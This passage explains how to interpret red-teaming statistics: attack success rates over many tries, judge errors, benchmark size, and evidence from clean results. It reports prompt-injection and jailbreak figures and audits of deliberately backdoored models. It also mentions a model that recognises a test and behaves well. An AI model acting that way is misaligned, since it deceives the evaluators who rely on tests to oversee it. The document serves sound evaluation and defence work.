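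Real systems tend to fall between these extremes. Three sets of results show how far the formula can be from what testers observed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark, and Anthropic's report on Opus 5 includes results for other companies' models on a later one. The third set comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), in which staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried prompt injections for five malicious tasks, 25 times each, on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

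| System tested | Source | Success on one try | Tries | Observed success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | Nearly 100% |

The formula overestimates every time. Differences between targets would produce this error, since attacks on easy targets succeed within the first few tries while attacks on hard ones keep failing. An evaluator who knows only the one-try rate shouldn't use the formula to estimate a persistent attacker's success rate, except as a rough upper limit for someone who keeps repeating the same kind of attack.

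Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better estimate. They give each request its own chance of success and describe the spread of those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the success rate is then approximately

1 − c × N^(−α)

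where c and α depend on the spread. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the rate climbs slowly. If α is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in tries halves the share of requests that still hold out.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately gave an average error of 12.0 points, usually because it predicted too low a rate. If all 100 tries at a request fail, its estimated chance of success per try is zero, although the real chance may be one in 500. The simple formula can therefore overestimate success when it uses one average p for all requests, and underestimate it when it uses a separate p for each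 request, estimated from a limited number of tries.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth. A single rate therefore can't rank the two methods for every attacker.

All these calculations leave out what people do between tries. An attacker may learn from each refusal and become more likely to succeed, or a company may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Anthropic points out that, compared with its automated attacker, real attackers usually have fewer chances to practise and a greater risk of detection. The number of tries to count therefore depends partly on the company's monitoring.

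### Requests that aren't harmful

Even with equal numbers of tries, a success rate can be invalid because the test requests don't match the goals in the threat model. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to break the usage policies of large AI companies. When sent once without any attack, these requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and over 80% of the time in some categories.

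Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The "adult content" category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged two clearly acceptable to answer under OpenAI's policy at the time, seven borderline and one a clear violation. Several only asked whether the model could do something the policy forbids. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy, but a model that followed the policy perfectly could also have scored badly on this test.

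Attack success rates are also hard to compare between kinds of harm. If a model complies with 40% of requests about fraud and 10% of requests about weapons, its fraud safeguards may be weaker, or the fraud requests may just be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a postgraduate exam in another. If both sets of requests came from real use of the product, the comparison would show which kind of harmful request the model more often complies with in practice, but not which safeguard would resist a determined attacker for longer.

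### Judges that make different mistakes

A judge can miss harmful responses and can flag harmless ones. The share of harmful responses that it correctly flags is its true-positive rate, and the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. If p is the real success rate on one try, the rate an evaluator should expect to observe is

observed rate = p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate)

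Suppose an evaluator collects 2,000 responses from each of two systems. System A gives a harmful response 5% of the time, and System B does so 10% of the time. The judge correctly flags 90% of harmful responses from both systems, but it also wrongly flags 15% of A's harmless responses and 5% of B's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 90 | 180 |
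| Harmless responses flagged | 285 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 375 | 270 |
| Observed rate | 18.75% | 13.5% |
| Real rate | 5% | 10% |

System A is twice as safe by this measure but looks worse. Successful attacks on it are rare, so nearly all of its responses are harmless, and false alarms outnumber real successes even when the false-positive rate is modest. This problem gets worse as safeguards improve.

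An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For system A, this gives (18.75 − 15) / (90 − 15), or 5%. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes in the estimated error rates. If the evaluator thought the false-positive rate was 13% instead of 15%, the estimate for A would be about 7.5%. Estimating a 15% false-positive rate to within 2 points would require about 1,200 harmless responses with reliable human labels, with a separate set for each system.

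A judge can distort the comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each system have a real success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the observed rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed harms on the second.

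Changing the judge can also reverse a published ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024). A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. At least one judge must have been badly wrong about at least one model.

False alarms also build up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, and an attack counts as successful when any of 392 responses is flagged, the measured success rate against a perfectly safe system will be about 98%. A careless comparison therefore favors methods that rely on many tries, because they get more chances both to succeed and to be wrongly counted as successful.

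*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how judge errors can distort a ranking of attack methods. The study collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, then compared the labels with the verdicts of four automatic judges. In one comparison, a method based on many tries had the highest reported success rate, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

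On a balanced selection of the labelled responses, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. One judge's accuracy on plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. These figures understate the judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that a fifth automatic judge had already flagged. That left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. For the same reason, the correction accounts for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the fifth judge missed.

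Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them disagreed with the human labels. Collecting several flagged responses for each request, instead of stopping at the first, worked better because it makes it more likely that at least one is actually harmful.

### Changing only the judge

Companies also use automatic scanners, which send a model many prepared attacks and report a success rate for each category. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rates depend on the judge. They ran Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, repeatedly with 25 categories of attack and collected about 23,000 responses from three models: Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

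Most of Garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as looking for standard refusal phrases. A rule like this can count an unexpectedly worded refusal as a successful attack. Erez and colleagues had another language model, Grok 4.1, judge the same attacks and responses again. In 22 of the 25 categories, the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, and in one of these on 97%.

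Two judges can disagree often and still produce similar success rates. If they disagree about 30 of 100 responses, their rates could differ by as much as 30 percentage points, or not at all if the disagreements cancel out. Erez and colleagues estimate that a category's rate could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculated this range from how often Grok 4.1 disagreed with a third judge, as if all of Grok's errors ran in the same direction, so it is closer to a worst case than to an observed shift.

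The third judge is part of the proposed correction. A scanner's operator first compares two judges to find the categories where they often disagree. An independent model, here GPT-5.2, then checks the responses in those categories without seeing the earlier verdicts, and the operator uses its answers to decide which judge to keep for each category. Garak's own judges matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok 4.1 matched them 89% of the time.

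Fixed rules did better than a language model in four of the 22 unstable categories, so replacing every rule wasn't the best choice. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements and fell slightly when Erez and colleagues replaced the rest. The first few replacements raised accuracy to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan, while replacing all the rules cost $5.25. A majority vote among three language models did no better than Grok 4.1 alone.

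The 89% measures agreement between two language models, which may make the same mistakes. To check GPT-5.2, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, and the model agreed with 93% of the labels. That is encouraging, but 200 responses across 25 categories is only about eight per category. GPT-5.2's errors were 10 false alarms and 4 misses. The method is useful for finding rates that shouldn't be trusted yet, but an operator who wants to publish a precise rate would still need human labels for the most important categories.

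### Which comparisons survive

In *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that attack success rates generally shouldn't be compared across time, settings or systems. Their 2026 argument is easier to defend because they explain when comparison is justified. A company that took the earlier conclusion literally couldn't use these rates to check whether a repair had worked, which is one of their best uses.

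The case for that use is partly mathematical. The formula for judge error can be rewritten as

observed rate = (false-positive rate) + p × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the judge's error rates stay the same and it flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the expected measured rate falls whenever the real rate falls. With a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate, a drop in the real rate from 20% to 10% would appear as a drop from 22% to 13.5%. Both measured rates are too high and the improvement looks 1.5 points too small, but the company would correctly conclude that the repair helped. Using the same requests before and after the repair also removes much of the random variation that comes from the choice of requests.

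Anthropic's coding test measured attack success rates against Opus 5 with and without probes, which check material from tools for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The two rates can be compared because the model, scenarios, attacker and number of tries stayed the same. With the probes, the success rate fell from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4. This is good evidence that the probes stop many of this attacker's attempts, but an attacker who practised against them might do better.

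A fix can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose a company's new safeguard cuts harmful responses from 10% to 5% but makes the model explain its refusals at length, and the judge wrongly labels more of these refusals as harmful. If the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 15%, the observed rate rises from 13.5% to 18.75%, as in the comparison of systems A and B. The company might then abandon a safeguard that works. It could detect the problem by having people label a sample of responses from before and after the change.

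Comparing successive models is harder because attacks go out of date. On the later Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful prompt injection within 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This fairly compares how well the two models resist that set of 1,130 attacks. But CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, was still vulnerable to new ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed for the new model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. A falling success rate on a fixed set of attacks can therefore mean that safeguards have improved in general or only against known attacks.

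Comparing different companies' models is sometimes reasonable even when the test conditions aren't equal. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries 20.0% of the time, ten times the figure for Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the public versions of its competitors' models may have had some. Any such safeguards could only have helped the competitors, so they don't weaken the conclusion that Opus 5 resisted these attacks better. But Anthropic warns against directly comparing the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because some of the attacks came from a competition in which people had attacked that model.

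A ranking on one benchmark may not hold on another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injection succeeded within 15 tries in 20.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite order, with average rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Both sets of results may be accurate, since the attacks, test environments and ways of counting differed. A customer choosing among the three versions would need to know which test was closer to their own use.

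Rankings of attack methods have a similar limit. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if a judge called it harmful ten times in a row, rather than once. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the order of the methods stayed the same. The researchers conclude that rankings are reliable even when the absolute rates are too high. Their evidence is limited because some results came from only ten requests, so one changed verdict would move the rate by 10 percentage points. Repeating the judgment also removes only random errors. A judge that consistently mistakes one method's odd-looking output for harmful content will do so all ten times. The rankings in the work of Feng and colleagues and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* changed for other reasons, namely more tries in one case and a correction for false alarms in the other.

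An identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. If a developer has trained its new model on the test requests, the same test no longer measures the same thing. A company checking a Canadian chatbot for abusive language needs different requests, and perhaps different judges, in English and French. It can still compare the two rates if it uses one definition of abuse and checks that each test measures it properly.

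Anyone who publishes an attack success rate should report the success criteria, the source of the requests, the number of tries and how they were combined, the safeguards in use, and the judge's error rates for each system and attack method. If people carried out the attacks, their instructions should be reported too, because they affect what the attackers look for. How strongly a test supports a claim of safety depends more directly on how well it distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones than on the success rate, even when that rate is well measured. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. Keeping every response and verdict, not just the totals, would let other researchers recalculate the rate with a different judge or number of tries.

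## How much a clean result or a single failure proves

Sometimes the measured success rate is zero. Suppose a company sends its chatbot 520 harmful requests, the number in a widely used public set called AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. The company may just have been lucky. If each request has a chance p of getting a harmful answer and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate:

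p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 520 requests, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the real rate were higher, the company would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a bad reaction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends the rule but also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for reactions.

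A model with a failure rate below the 0.57% bound can still do a lot of harm. At a rate of 0.5%, a million similar requests would produce about 5,000 harmful answers, and a test of 520 requests would still find none 7% of the time.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three shows which harm rates would make the result unlikely. A likelihood ratio shows how much the result should change an evaluator's belief that the system is unsafe. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by the probability of the same result if the system is safe. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio to get the new odds. The nearly worthless procedure described earlier passed 90% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones, so the ratio for a pass is about 0.95 and the odds hardly change. If it passed only 10% of unsafe systems,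 the ratio would be about 0.11 and the odds would fall by a factor of about 9.5.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from APIsec Research Labs, applies this to benchmarks. If an unsafe system gives harmful answers at a rate p_u and an acceptable one at a lower rate p_s, the likelihood ratio for n clean answers is

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because 50% is the most common reduction in harm claimed in safety reports. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio for 520 clean answers is 0.073. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should lower that chance only from 50% to 44%. At these rates an unsafe system passes the test 59% of the time and an acceptable one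 77% of the time, so passing is weak evidence about which one the company has.

The number of clean answers needed to reach a chosen ratio τ is

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Clean answers needed to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
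| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many requests. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000. At that limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, not even help with chemical or biological weapons, because the real rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

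The right τ depends on how bad a mistake would be and on the starting odds. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, a clean result has to divide the odds that the system is unsafe by 100. At a 1% harm rate, that takes 915 requests. If the regulator starts out thinking the system has only a one in ten chance of being unsafe, the result has to divide the odds by only about 11, which takes 478 requests. Two regulators could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same clean result is good enough, even if they agree on how bad each mistake would be.

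The ratio also depends on how often the acceptable system used for comparison gives harmful answers. If it never does, the ratio for 520 clean answers at the 0.1% rate is 0.59 instead of 0.77.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Now suppose that exactly one of the 520 answers is harmful. The likelihood ratio becomes

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

If an unsafe system fails 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for a single failure is 1.54, which raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 61%. The clean result only lowered that chance from 50% to 44%. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The single failure is worth 0.625 bits and the clean result 0.375.

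When the safe rate p_s is half the unsafe rate p_u, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a p_u of about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for n = 520 requests. For rarer harms, the failure is stronger evidence. At a p_u of 0.01%, it provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the harm is more common, and Kaur uses this to argue that critics have been too hard on benchmarks. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, but at that rate the single failure is also evidence of safety. In 520 requests, the unsafe system would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one between two and three times, so one failure fits the acceptable system better. As Kaur acknowledges, a single failure points towards danger only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. A clean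 result is stronger evidence than such a failure only in the narrow range from about 0.13% to 0.27%.

These calculations also treat every harmful answer as equally bad. If the one failure is a working recipe for a nerve agent, the company has something to fix whatever the ratio.

### Discrimination

Red teams don't have to send a fixed list of requests. To cover other methods, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a procedure finds harm in an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it reports harm in an acceptable one. A clean run is then worth

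log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits

If a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean run is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. Two independent clean runs by this red team would divide the odds that the system is unsafe by 81.

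If the red team succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems, a clean run provides no evidence that a system is safe. This can happen when the requests are too mild or the judge flags harmless answers. If the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, even five clean runs provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean run by the first team. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe systems therefore doesn't show how much evidence a clean run provides.

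Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula, and the real rates are seldom known. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, which is a system known to have the dangerous property. Developers often build such systems, but Kaur finds that almost none report how often their tests catch them. Measuring q₀ is harder because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides models trained to have hidden behaviours, which serve as positive controls. It describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a planted objective. With only four teams, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a real one, so researchers train some of the AuditBench models not to confess when asked.

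*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) is one of the few papers to report both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Its AI agent caught 56.2% of maliciously trained models and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. An alarm from this agent therefore multiplies the odds of malicious training by about 56, while a clean verdict divides them by only about 2.3, because the agent misses about 44% of maliciously trained models.

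Evaluators can badly overstate a clean result by counting each request as a separate trial. When an expert sends a hundred requests, adapting each one to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1. Treating them as independent trials, all of them clean, would give an upper bound of about 0.05% on the chance that a request succeeds, at 95% confidence. Treated as a single campaign, they give an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds, at the same confidence level. To get a tighter bound, the developer would need more teams to start from scratch without sharing what they had learned.

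### Where the assumptions fail

The requests in a benchmark are rarely independent, because its designers often write many versions of the same idea, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of requests in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 requests count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur describes this correction as a rough guide.

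Repeated answers to the same request cause a similar problem. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported in its Claude 2 model card that 4 of the prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, which would be closer to what users experience.

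Collecting only one answer per request has the opposite weakness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get past the safeguards. They first collected each model's most likely answer to each request, and then 10,000 random ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
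|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the automatic judge, since false alarms build up over repeated tries. If the judge randomly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, even a perfectly safe model would get a figure of 63%. The figure for Olmo-3-7B is much lower, which suggests that the judge makes fewer random errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

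Angell and colleagues also found that importance sampling can estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

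Kaur's claim about rare harms applies to ordinary sampling with roughly independent trials. Kaur says the limit would change if someone found a more efficient way to draw out rare harms. Importance sampling partly answers the claim because it does this for a given request, but the evaluator needs access to the model's internals and still has to know which requests to send.

For models whose internals the evaluator can't access, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If one prompt in ten leads to mildly excessive use of computing resources, and one in ten of those leads to something worse, two more one-in-ten steps lead to an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The method produced estimates for severe resource use in 12 models.

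Developers can also try to predict failures among requests they haven't sent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous requests to a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. Across all their settings, the forecasts for the worst request were too low 34% of the time. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* identifies one reason forecasts can be too low. The test set may miss a rare kind of failure that users will run into.

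The judge has to be accurate enough and stay the same throughout the evaluation. If it misses half of all harmful answers, 520 clean verdicts put the upper bound on the real harm rate at about 1.15%, compared with 0.57% if it missed none. Switching to a stricter judge changes what counts as harm, so the evaluator has to redo the calculation with a new rate.

A clean result also applies only to requests like those in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A model with this weakness could pass a test of only present-tense requests, however many it included.

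Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they may still represent attacks well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

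Finally, the model has to behave the same way in the test as in use. If an unsafe model recognises a test and behaves well, q₁ falls but the model is no safer.

### Eight test suites

Kaur checked whether eight well-known test suites are large enough to support the claims people base on them. Seven have at least 299 requests, enough that a system with a 1% harm rate would pass without giving a harmful response less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 requests, and the largest suite has 2,100. A system with that rate would pass AdvBench 59.4% of the time and StrongREJECT, the 313-request set that Angell and colleagues used, 73.1% of the time.

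Comparing two models takes more data than checking that one model's harm rate is low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator would need about 3,679 requests per model. The suites' chances of detecting that drop ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 requests) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 requests), with AdvBench at 22.6%. If the starting rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough to detect a drop to 4%.

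These figures may be too pessimistic because Kaur treats the results for the two models as unrelated samples. Evaluators normally send both models the same requests, which removes some of the random variation.

The audit is also limited because Kaur used only the size of each suite and assumed the harm rates. SafetyBench, the strongest by this measure, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and the 250 XSTest requests are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much. A perfect score on either wouldn't show how often a model gives harmful answers. Kaur acknowledges these differences and says the figures don't rank the suites by quality.

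### Finding a capability and failing to find it

In capability evaluations, the gap between how much a success proves and how much a failure proves is even wider. If a model breaks into a computer and another team can reproduce the result, the model has that capability. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the capability, or the evaluator may have used a poor harness.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The 5% was a true lower bound on what the model could do, but a company that took it for an upper bound would have underestimated the model by a factor of 20.

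Reproducing a success matters because tests can produce false ones. If a test wrongly reports success for 5% of systems that lack a capability, a single reported success multiplies the odds that a system has the capability by at most 20. One success also doesn't show that the model will succeed reliably, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes reliability in its definition of a capability.

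Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed evaluation alone is not strong evidence that a capability is absent, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about red-teaming.

A failure to draw out a capability can still be good evidence that a model lacks it, if the procedure usually succeeds on models that have it. Suppose a team uses one harness on ten models known to have a capability and draws it out of nine. If the team then fails with a new model that resembles those ten, the odds that the new model has the capability should fall by a factor of about ten. The failure doesn't prove that the capability is absent, and a better harness might reveal it later.

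How much a clean result proves depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. They think evaluators might manage this against amateurs but perhaps not against a state. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had found, so a clean result is weaker evidence against that risk.

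An evaluator can also make the narrower claim that a model succeeds less often than some chosen rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a standard statistical test. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

Even a precise limit on the success rate may not show how dangerous a longer task is. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues divided the task "Implement paper" into four milestones and had Gemini 1.0 models attempt each one ten times from a prepared starting point. The models failed all 40 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, 2026) asked how many attempts a model could then make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

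The answer depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. If success has the same probability p at every milestone, 40 failures in a row are consistent with a p of up to about 8.8%. A model that has to start again after every failure needs four successes in a row, and at that upper limit the probability of this is p⁴, or about one in 16,600. Counting each try at a milestone as an attempt, it could make at least 169 attempts before its risk of succeeding might pass 1%. A model that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so it could make only 10 attempts before its risk might pass 1%.

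An AI agent that can save its work can therefore be much more dangerous than one that can't, even if their test records are identical. Both limits also depend on the assumption, which the test doesn't check, that an agent is no more likely to succeed at a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

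### These questions or questions like them

A score is also evidence about both accuracy on the questions in the test and accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

Suppose a model answers the same 160 of 200 questions correctly every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy still has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Asking the same questions again doesn't reduce this margin.

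A second model also scores 80%, but it has an 80% chance of getting any given question right. Asking this model every question ten times would reduce its margin of error from 5.5 points to about 1.8. The general formula for the variance of the estimated accuracy is

B/n + W/(nK)

where n is the number of questions, K is the number of tries at each, B is how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and W is how much its results vary from one try to the next on the same question. Extra tries reduce only the second term.

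Keller and colleagues recommend estimating these quantities with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds that an AI system answers a question correctly equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population and estimates them together with the abilities, using every system's answers. The results are more precise than a simple average if the model's assumptions hold, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

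The study tested the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracies but different margins of error. The usual calculation, which treats the score as a simple average, made the margins too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its margins for generalized accuracy were valid but wider than the mixed model's. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study, some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class. A company choosing between two such models could not tell from these results which would do better on similar questions.

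Unlike the averages, the mixed model also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions proved to be for them. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a group of models scored about 83% on average. In the task about reading small tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. In the task about logical fallacies, their scores varied less from question to question, but they were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task and from repeating questions in the fallacy task.

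The same distinction applies to harmful requests. If a company sends each of its 520 requests 100 times and gets 52,000 clean answers, the upper bound on the average harm rate for those requests falls to about 0.006%. But up to 0.57% of similar requests could still produce a harmful answer every time. The 0.57% figure assumes the 520 are a random sample of the wider class, but in practice somebody wrote or selected them.

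An AI agent's results also vary with the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. Some models work better with a particular harness on a particular benchmark, which can change a ranking even if the models' average abilities stay the same. Adding tasks to one benchmark run in one harness wouldn't reveal this.

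## Whether red-teaming finds the problems that matter

A developer needs the individual findings to decide which failure to repair first, because even a precise failure rate doesn't show this. The findings vary a lot in quality.

### What makes a finding good

Suppose a red team reports that a shop's chatbot gave a tester another customer's home address. How useful this is to the shop depends on six things:

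1. The finding should be reproducible. Testers can check this by repeating the attack and counting the successes.
2. It should be real. The chatbot may have made up the address, or an automatic judge may have misread a refusal. People can check a sample of findings to estimate how many are false.
3. It should be severe. A leaked address matters more than a leaked order number, and experts can score the likely harm.
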